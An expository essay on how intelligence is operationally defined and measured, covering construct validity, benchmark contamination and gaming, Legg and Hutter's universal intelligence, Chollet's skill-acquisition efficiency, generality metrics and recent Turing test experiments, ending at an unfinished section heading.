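# Operational definitions of intelligence and why benchmarks are hard to protect from gaming

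## Turning intelligence into something a test can measure

An operational definition of intelligence defines it by a measurement procedure, which specifies the test, the conditions, and how to score the answers. For a century, psychologists have used such definitions to compare people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to compare machines, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmark scores to help decide which changes to an AI system count as improvements, and both sides cite them in arguments about whether machines have become generally intelligent.

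In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) recall a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts on human intelligence gave two dozen different definitions. Fifty-two professors later signed a common definition that includes the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly. Gignac and Szodorai object that it is a list of examples. It also does not specify which problems a test should contain, how hard they should be, or how many correct answers make a person or a program intelligent. Intelligence, like reasoning and reading comprehension, is a construct, meaning an ability that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test results.

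Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of examples, called training data. A test set is a separate collection of questions that developers keep out of training so that a good score reflects more than memorization.

### Bridgman's rod and Boring's remark

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of the operational view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that his laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and that every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. A physicist in that position has to wonder what a statement about pressure means until somebody builds a new gauge.

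Bridgman's main example is length. To find the length of a house lot, a person lays a rod end to end along it and counts. To find the length of a large tract of land, a surveyor sights along beams of light and calculates from the angles. For more distant stars, astronomers roughly infer length from a star's brightness and spectrum. Bridgman concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", so two sets of operations define two concepts, which should strictly have two names. People can use the single word "length" because the rod and the light beam give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both apply. Bridgman considered that agreement a practical reason to keep the word, but not proof that both methods measure the same quantity.

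Psychology had produced its own version four years earlier. Intelligence testing had become a public controversy in the United States after the army tested its recruits during the First World War. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann warned that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test," a sentence that has been associated with the field ever since.

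Boring claimed less than the slogan suggests. Boring called the definition narrow, regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, and offered the definition as a starting point until further observation allowed them to extend it. This was a reasonable place to start because the differences between people in a large group come out roughly the same from one intelligence test to another. The separate parts of a test (arithmetic, verbal relations, logical relations) also correlate, though less closely. Boring thought that each part draws on both a special ability and a "common factor", and that the special abilities cancel out when the parts are added up. There is therefore no test of pure intelligence, because the common factor always appears together with some special ability. Boring also accepted that the tests had limits, and saw no reason to doubt the competence of some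 army surgeons who had scored low.

### When the test simply is the concept

Taken literally, the slogan implies that no test of intelligence could be wrong. If a concept means nothing more than the method used to measure it, the method is automatically valid, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Donald Gillies. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. Critics of that definition could say only that they use the word differently.

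The operational view also multiplies concepts, since each procedure defines its own. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature, when its aim is a simple and unified account. Bridgman's partial answer, which seems fair, was that two procedures might measure the same thing, but somebody has to demonstrate it. Still, a strict follower of Bridgman can never call a new test a *better* test of the same ability, which is what the makers of new benchmarks usually want to say.

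The debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how different tests can define different concepts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked the claim that current systems amount to AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against rival definitions. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychometric profile or efficiency in learning new skills. Under a definition based on economic value, the claim could not be judged without data on whether machines had replaced workers. These particular results deserve little weight now, because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The disagreement between the definitions is more durable, because they measure different things. If a system one day met all of them,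 the dispute would end in practice, much as agreement between a rod and a light beam settles a measurement of length, but this would not show that the definitions had been about one quantity.

Boring's remark has a poor reputation among psychologists, but it has defenders. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, start from a model in which mental abilities strengthen one another and have no single common cause. If that model is right, the common factor is only an index, a weighted sum of the answers, and there is no hidden quantity that the test could measure wrongly. The choice between two such indexes is then practical and depends mainly on how well each one predicts other things. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it brings back an outside standard, because an index that predicts nothing is a bad index even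 if its makers call it intelligence.

Prediction is also what makes the definition difficult to apply to machines. IQ scores are taken seriously because, among people, they correlate with one another and with outcomes such as school achievement. Chen argues that we cannot assume these correlations hold for AI systems. Engineers have built programs specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and a model may score well because its training data overlapped with the test. So a program's score of 130 may not support any of the guesses we could make about a person with the same score.

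### Construct validity

Psychologists eventually found a way to keep their measurements without equating them with the concept being measured. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct the test is supposed to measure. Asking about it makes sense only if the construct is more than whatever the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) showed how to investigate construct validity in that case in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

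Cronbach and Meehl compared Alfred Binet's intelligence scale to the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch. The height of a mercury column roughly agreed with touch, gave different observers the same reading, and showed physical regularities more clearly. For example, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time. By the time the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands, touch, the original standard, had become less trustworthy than the thermometer. They thought a similar change had happened with Binet's scale. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores agreed with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's schoolwork.

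We trust thermometers because a web of laws and successful predictions supports them. Cronbach and Meehl called such a web a nomological network. The network also means that we don't need a separate concept for each measuring procedure. Two different procedures measure the same thing if well-supported theory ties both to one construct, so physicists can speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room although no single procedure covers both. Intelligence has far fewer such laws and predictions behind it than temperature does, and machine intelligence has even fewer.

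There are several kinds of evidence for a test's validity. Content validity is how well the test covers its subject. An arithmetic test without division, for example, leaves out part of arithmetic. Predictive validity is how well scores predict later performance outside the test. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other methods for measuring the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't agree too closely with tests of something else. Cronbach and Meehl listed content and predictive validity alongside construct validity, but writers on AI benchmarks now tend to treat all four as evidence for construct validity.

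Discriminant validity is the easiest kind of validity to forget. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) illustrates it with a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states. If social intelligence were a distinct ability, these parts should have correlated more with one another than with an ordinary test of mental alertness. They correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The humour part correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension part of the mental alertness test, and the mental-states part at 0.47 with its vocabulary part. As far as anyone could tell, the social intelligence test measured an ability that existing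 tests already measured. A benchmark for "reasoning" that mostly rewards knowledge would have the same defect.

Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on it. The square of the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variation (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity can account for at most 84%. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, 36% becomes a tentative lower bound. Narrowing the wide range between 36% and 84% would require more studies.

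### Phenomenon, task, metric, claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language model benchmarks. It divides a benchmark and its use into four parts: the phenomenon, which is the ability of interest; the task that stands in for it; the metric that scores the answers; and the claim that people make about the phenomenon from the scores.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, as their worked example. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to read a problem and give a short answer, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the answer is identical to the stored one. This metric measures reasoning imperfectly, since a model that reasons well but gets the last subtraction wrong scores the same as a model that understood nothing. GSM8K's creators knew that arithmetic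 could get in the way and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather let models answer with a mathematical expression and have the scoring program evaluate it, so that scores do not depend on whether a model has a calculator. The problems also require reading comprehension, and a total score cannot show which skill failed.

GSM8K is stronger in other respects. Its creators wrote the problems from scratch, aimed for variety, had people check them before release, and reported results over several runs. But models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same type, probably because test items or close variants of them had got into the training data, a problem known as contamination. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.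 The same scores can support the narrow claim without supporting the broad one, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying what it is valid for.

GSM8K is better than most. To assess benchmarks more generally, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The machine learning papers covered 2018 to 2024, and the language processing papers covered 2020 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 papers, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

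Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about four in ten papers had a definition that researchers widely accept.

The tasks often came from readily available datasets, which supplied all the items in 12.3% of the papers and some of the items in another 27.0%. Reusing material this way can distort scores in ways that are hard to spot. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition often reused in benchmarks, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore gives little indication of how well the model handles large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

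Exact matching was used at least in part by 81.3% of the papers, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is a difference between models or luck. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did appeared in 53.4% of the papers. That figure overstates the evidence, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

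The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, including some influential ones. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exact percentages could shift a little, but a few disputed codings seem unlikely to raise the 16% figure to an acceptable level.

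Further problems arise once a benchmark is in use. One is saturation, when the top models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them reliably. Another is gaming, which means raising a score without a matching improvement in the ability being measured, whether or not anyone intends to. Cronbach and Meehl had already described this in schools, where coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers spend years trying to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it.

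## Formal definitions based on many environments and on learning speed

Any benchmark covers a small selection of tasks, so a technique can suit the benchmark and be of little use elsewhere. Two formal definitions of intelligence are meant to avoid this problem. One scores a system on every task that a computer could set, and the other scores how efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to it. Both can be written as equations, but nobody can calculate either for a real AI system. They are still useful because they make explicit some choices that the makers of practical tests also face and often leave unstated.

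### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed expert definitions of intelligence into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on. In each round the environment produces an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. Rewards replace instructions because a tester can't assume that a machine understands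 a goal explained in words. The tester instead rewards the right behaviour, as an animal trainer does.

In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and earns a reward for a correct guess. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so the best strategy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will work this out after some rounds and change its guess.

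The value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. In the coin game, the rewards would have to shrink from round to round to meet this limit. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate is more common, but then somebody has to choose the rate, and any fixed rate gives too little weight to goals that take long enough to reach.

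The values then have to be combined into one score. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complex ones, and they measure complexity by program length. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. Each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, which gives the formula:

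Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is a sum over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that meets the limit on total reward. Each term is the agent's expected reward in that environment multiplied by the environment's weight.

In simple cases the formula ranks agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high reward at chess but little anywhere else, and chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue, because it does better than chance in a great many simple environments. Agents that remember more of their history or plan further ahead score higher still.

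Υ can't be computed, and the main obstacle is K. A tester could be certain that a 40-bit program is the shortest one for some environment only by ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will ever stop. The tester can therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever confirming that one is the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes Υ as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the value but can't determine how close it has come.

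Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were proposing a definition, not a test. They compared their definition to that of randomness. A random sequence has no significant pattern, but in practice people can check for only a limited list of patterns. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Defining intelligence as a score on a fixed benchmark has the same problem, which is probably the best argument for a definition that goes beyond any test. A practical test could run the agent in randomly generated environments and weight the results by program length. Its score would be an estimate that depends on how the tester generated the sample.

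### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Program length depends on the programming language, so a task that takes one line in one language may take twenty in another. This matters little for measuring the complexity of long strings, because any universal computer can simulate any other by running a fixed translation program. Switching machines therefore changes K by at most the length of that program. But a difference of a few bits can change how agents rank.

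Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On machine 1, the shortest program for A takes 3 bits and the shortest for B takes 5. On machine 2, the lengths are swapped. One agent earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, and another does the reverse.

| Agent | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only in A | 2^(−3) = 1/8 | 2^(−5) = 1/32 |
| Succeeds only in B | 2^(−5) = 1/32 | 2^(−3) = 1/8 |

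The A specialist is four times as intelligent as the B specialist on machine 1 and a quarter as intelligent on machine 2, even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted. Its results concern universal priors, which assign every environment a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing such a prior.

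One construction uses an environment in which the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward at all. The construction gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their original proportions. An agent that happens to choose the rewarded action scores more than 0.999, while any agent that chooses the other scores less than 0.001, however capable it is in other environments.

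The same method works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from the theory of AIXI, and AIXI achieves the highest possible Υ when both use the same reference machine. On a suitably chosen second machine, AIXI scores almost zero while other agents score almost 1. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among the strengths of their measure, but eight years later Hutter and Jan Leike called the measure "entirely subjective".

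Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. An agent that was never worse and sometimes better would rank higher on every machine. Since there is no such agent, if two agents' results differ in any environment, the first ranks higher on some machine and the second ranks higher on another.

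These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how short a program other machines need to imitate them, but the method gives no stable answer. Another proposal is to allow only machines that are easy to translate to and from an agreed standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. A sensible person can still reject a machine on which doing nothing counts as brilliant, but the formula can't rank anything until someone has judged which machine to use.

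### The no-free-lunch theorems

Weighting all problems equally to avoid that judgement would leave no method ahead of any other. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, a program might see the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and have to predict the next one. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so a program that expects the pattern to continue is right exactly as often as one that expects it to break.

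Some critics concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems assume equal weights, while their measure gives simple environments more weight. That answers the objection, but it means that agents' scores differ only because of the weighting, so the weighting needs a good defence.

Their defence is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, and examiners would not accept that answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal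 to Occam's razor.

A simplicity weighting still seems a reasonable choice. The world has many regularities with short descriptions, so a learner that expected none would do badly. Some such preference is also hard to avoid, because the weights on an infinite list of environments can have a finite total only if they eventually shrink towards zero. These arguments support a general preference for simplicity, but they can't settle whether A or B is the simpler environment when two ordinary computers give results that differ by two bits.

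### Why Chollet measures learning instead of skill

Legg and Hutter score an agent's results and ignore how it achieves them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, and they say they do not care how inefficient it is. (Their measure does reward an agent for learning quickly within an environment, because slow learners miss rewards.)

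In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took nearly the opposite view. He argued that a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into the system or giving it enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

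In the extreme case, a developer could fill a table with a dense sample of the situations in a game and a good action for each. The program would find the stored situation closest to the current one and copy its action. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it could generalise only to situations very close to those in the table. In 2019, Chollet thought the deep learning systems of the time were conceptually similar to this table. The argument that enough data can produce skill with little ability to generalise doesn't depend on that comparison.

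Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, with abilities that could also have let them learn many other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chen points out that people already make a similar distinction between children, and tend to call them gifted for learning quickly rather than for knowing many facts.

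### The terms of Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. The definition applies to a *scope*, the set of tasks under comparison. Each task has a threshold of skill that counts as solving it and a value for how much anyone cares about it, which Chollet acknowledges is subjective.

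The remaining terms also rely on shortest programs. *Priors* are the share of a task's shortest solution that the system already contains before training. Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, but writing it takes only 700 bits if the untrained system is available to build on. The system's priors for that task are 0.3. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts, so a system that contains an encyclopedia receives almost no penalty for it on a puzzle about shapes.

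*Experience* is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training, also measured as a share of the solution's length. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten examples, the next ninety add nothing to its experience, while all hundred add to the experience of a slow learner that needs them.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing once the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly is known. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line, using two training examples, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule that fits them is "positive numbers are true", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which should be labelled "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the simplest rule had passed the test, the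 generalisation difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have contributed nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter's weighting favours agents that expect simple explanations, whereas a task adds to the score under Chollet's formula only if the simplest explanation of past examples is not enough to solve it.

Ordinary test sets check whether a system can handle items it hasn't seen. Chollet is interested in *developer-aware generalisation*, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. If an engineer works out the trick to a type of IQ puzzle and writes it into a program, the program will solve new puzzles of that type, but the engineer did the generalising. When measuring generalisation difficulty, the formula therefore treats everything in the untrained system, including whatever the developer put there, as already known. A test of this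 ability needs tasks that developers don't know in advance, and Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to provide them.

For a single task, the score is roughly:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all tasks in the scope. It also weights each possible course of training by its probability and counts only those in which the system reaches the threshold, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

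In a hypothetical example, two systems reach the same level of skill on a task, and we set value times skill to 1. The first has priors of 0.1, experience of 0.3 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second has the same experience, but its developer built in half of the solution. Its priors are therefore 0.5 and its generalisation difficulty is 0.2, so it scores 0.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25. Chollet's formula gives the first system a score six times as high, while a benchmark that measures only skill would give both systems the same score.

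### What nobody can measure for a large model

A tester can measure a large language model's skill, and can choose the scope, thresholds and values. Nobody can yet measure its priors, its experience or the generalisation difficulty of a task for it. All three depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which is uncomputable, like K in Legg and Hutter's formula. Estimates don't help much. Any working solution gives an upper limit on the shortest length, but priors depend on the difference between two shortest lengths, which we can't infer from upper limits on both. These quantities also depend on the reference machine, which could matter a great deal for a puzzle with a short rule, though it hardly matters for a very long solution.

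The tester also has to decide when the model's training begins. If the starting point is the untrained network, its priors are small and its whole training set counts as experience. If the starting point is the finished model, most of that information counts as priors. The formula adds priors and experience, which reduces the problem, but the tester would still have to know how much of the training data was relevant to the task and new to the model.

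Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing those priors explicitly. Chollet's own list, drawn from a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth, covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Large language models don't meet this condition because they have already been trained on a vast amount of text. A test can limit the number of examples given for each puzzle, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

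Even if all the terms were measurable, it would be odd to equate intelligence with efficient learning. Chollet regards the fixed program that training produces as a product of intelligence, no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes intelligence from learning efficiency, which it defines as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. A deployed system that has stopped learning therefore has zero learning efficiency but still has some intelligence, because it keeps the structure it has built up. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. This seems right, since an elderly doctor who no longer learns new techniques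 but still solves difficult cases is intelligent in the ordinary sense.

Chollet offered this definition as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition. Even without exact numbers, a tester can use it to ask specific questions about any impressive score, such as what the system knew beforehand and how much practice it had. Aguilera Briones warns that a benchmark built on the definition may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

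### Whether human intelligence is general

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whose tasks should count. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that does not favour any species. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence always needs a scope, and that the range of human tasks is the only one we can currently assess meaningfully. On this view, human intelligence is broad but specialised, like physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow when psychologists asked them for the longest route instead.

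Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They say evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that we overlook our blind spots because we can't perceive them. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary chess software. They consider it a contradiction in terms for Chollet to call humans "general" in a limited sense. They also reject universal intelligence as a goal, citing the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment.

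Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. As Goldfeder and colleagues report the objection, a brain is general in the way a universal computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

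That is true, but it sets a standard that nothing could meet. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, and no physical system could store the answers to them. A better reply is that generality comes in degrees. A person who can learn plumbing, French and algebra has a more general ability than a chess program, even though both fail at most conceivable tasks. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people have a low ceiling at chess, not that they can learn only a few kinds of things. Chollet had already argued that comparing the highest skill two systems can reach does not compare their intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorems also don't apply to Legg and Hutter's weighted measure. Every agent has a position on the Υ scale, so the scale can be meaningful even if no real agent gets near the top.

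The criticism is still right that "general" is an incomplete description until someone names the range of tasks, and that human performance is a poor upper limit for machines. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing artificial general intelligence with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks that have utility. They don't define utility, so someone still has to choose which tasks count. Their metric also doesn't account for what a system knows at the start. By Chollet's argument, a developer could make a system learn quickly in the same way as making it skilled, by building in most of the answer.

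### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the word "intelligence" from evaluation and measuring only how widely and reliably a model performs. They argue that tests of intelligence often rest on two further, unnecessary assumptions: that some fixed set of tasks will always represent the ability, and that a real inner capacity explains the scores. They also note that models rank differently on ARC-AGI than on LMArena, a benchmark based on human preferences.

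One definition treats a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks, Q, which specifies how often each task comes up. Its proponents give the example of engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who assumes that only handball and badminton matter builds a robot that fails at polo. Training for the whole range of sports avoids this without requiring a theory of "athletic intelligence".

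This is a sensible way to evaluate a product, but the result still depends on how the tasks are weighted. The average has the same form as Legg and Hutter's sum, with Q in place of the simplicity weights. The best polo robot wins if Q is mostly polo, but it may lose if Q is mostly handball. However, people can argue about Q in terms of actual tasks, which is much easier than arguing about reference machines. Dhar and colleagues also show that testing on n independent tasks reduces the error in the estimated average by a factor of about √n, if the tester draws the tasks at random from Q.

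Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average also hides which tasks a model fails, so they add a second measure, generality, based on the curve of a model's success rate against task difficulty. Generality is 1 divided by the spread of that curve, so it is high for models that solve the easy tasks and fail all those beyond some difficulty. Used alone, this measure can give a less capable model the higher score. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 2. Their formula gives the first model a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 1.2, although the second solves every task the first does and more. A tester would have to report the level of ability as well.

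The best argument for keeping a separate concept of intelligence is about predicting performance on tasks outside Q. Dhar and colleagues argue that if overlapping task demands can explain why scores on different tasks correlate, there is no need to assume an inner capacity as well. They may be right, but a high average could still come from either broad learning ability or separate preparation for each task, and these lead to different predictions about a task outside Q. A company that wants a model for a known list of jobs can ignore the difference, and Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. But someone who wants to know how the model will handle unfamiliar work needs evidence about how it learns.

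## Definitions that compare machines with people

Other definitions of machine intelligence compare machines with people, the only agreed example of general intelligence. A tester then doesn't have to weight every possible environment or find the shortest program for a task. These definitions compare the two in conversation, on a list of mental abilities, by rank among skilled adults, or at paid work.

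### Turing's imitation game

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell the two apart, so a win rate of about 50%, the same as guessing, is enough. Unlike a fixed benchmark, the test lets the interrogator raise almost any subject and follow up on a weak answer, which is its main attraction.

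In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 students and 158 online workers. Games lasted up to five minutes, the length Turing had suggested. The machine was either a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o from OpenAI, or LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta) or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included to check whether interrogators were guessing, in which case they would have picked it as the human half the time. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

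| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people it played against. In a later experiment with 15-minute games and the same prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. So the short time limit in the earlier experiment does not explain its result, and language models have passed the standard form of the Turing test.

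But passing the test is weak evidence of intelligence, as the same experiments show. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and solve mathematics problems that ELIZA can't. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing its manner without improving its ability to reason.

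Interrogators also tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while they made small talk in 61% and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in 50%. Verdicts that treated a witness's ignorance as a sign of being human were among the most accurate, so a machine that knows more than any person must hide that knowledge to pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

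Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than half of its human opponents. But this shows only that the machine was convincing, and it may have convinced people through its style. They conclude that the game is better understood as a test of humanlikeness, or more exactly of how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of people. That would explain how a machine can beat real people. Expert interrogators with several hours and a cash prize would probably be harder to fool, but even with them, a highly intelligent machine would fail if it admitted to being a machine.

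### Scoring a machine on ten human abilities

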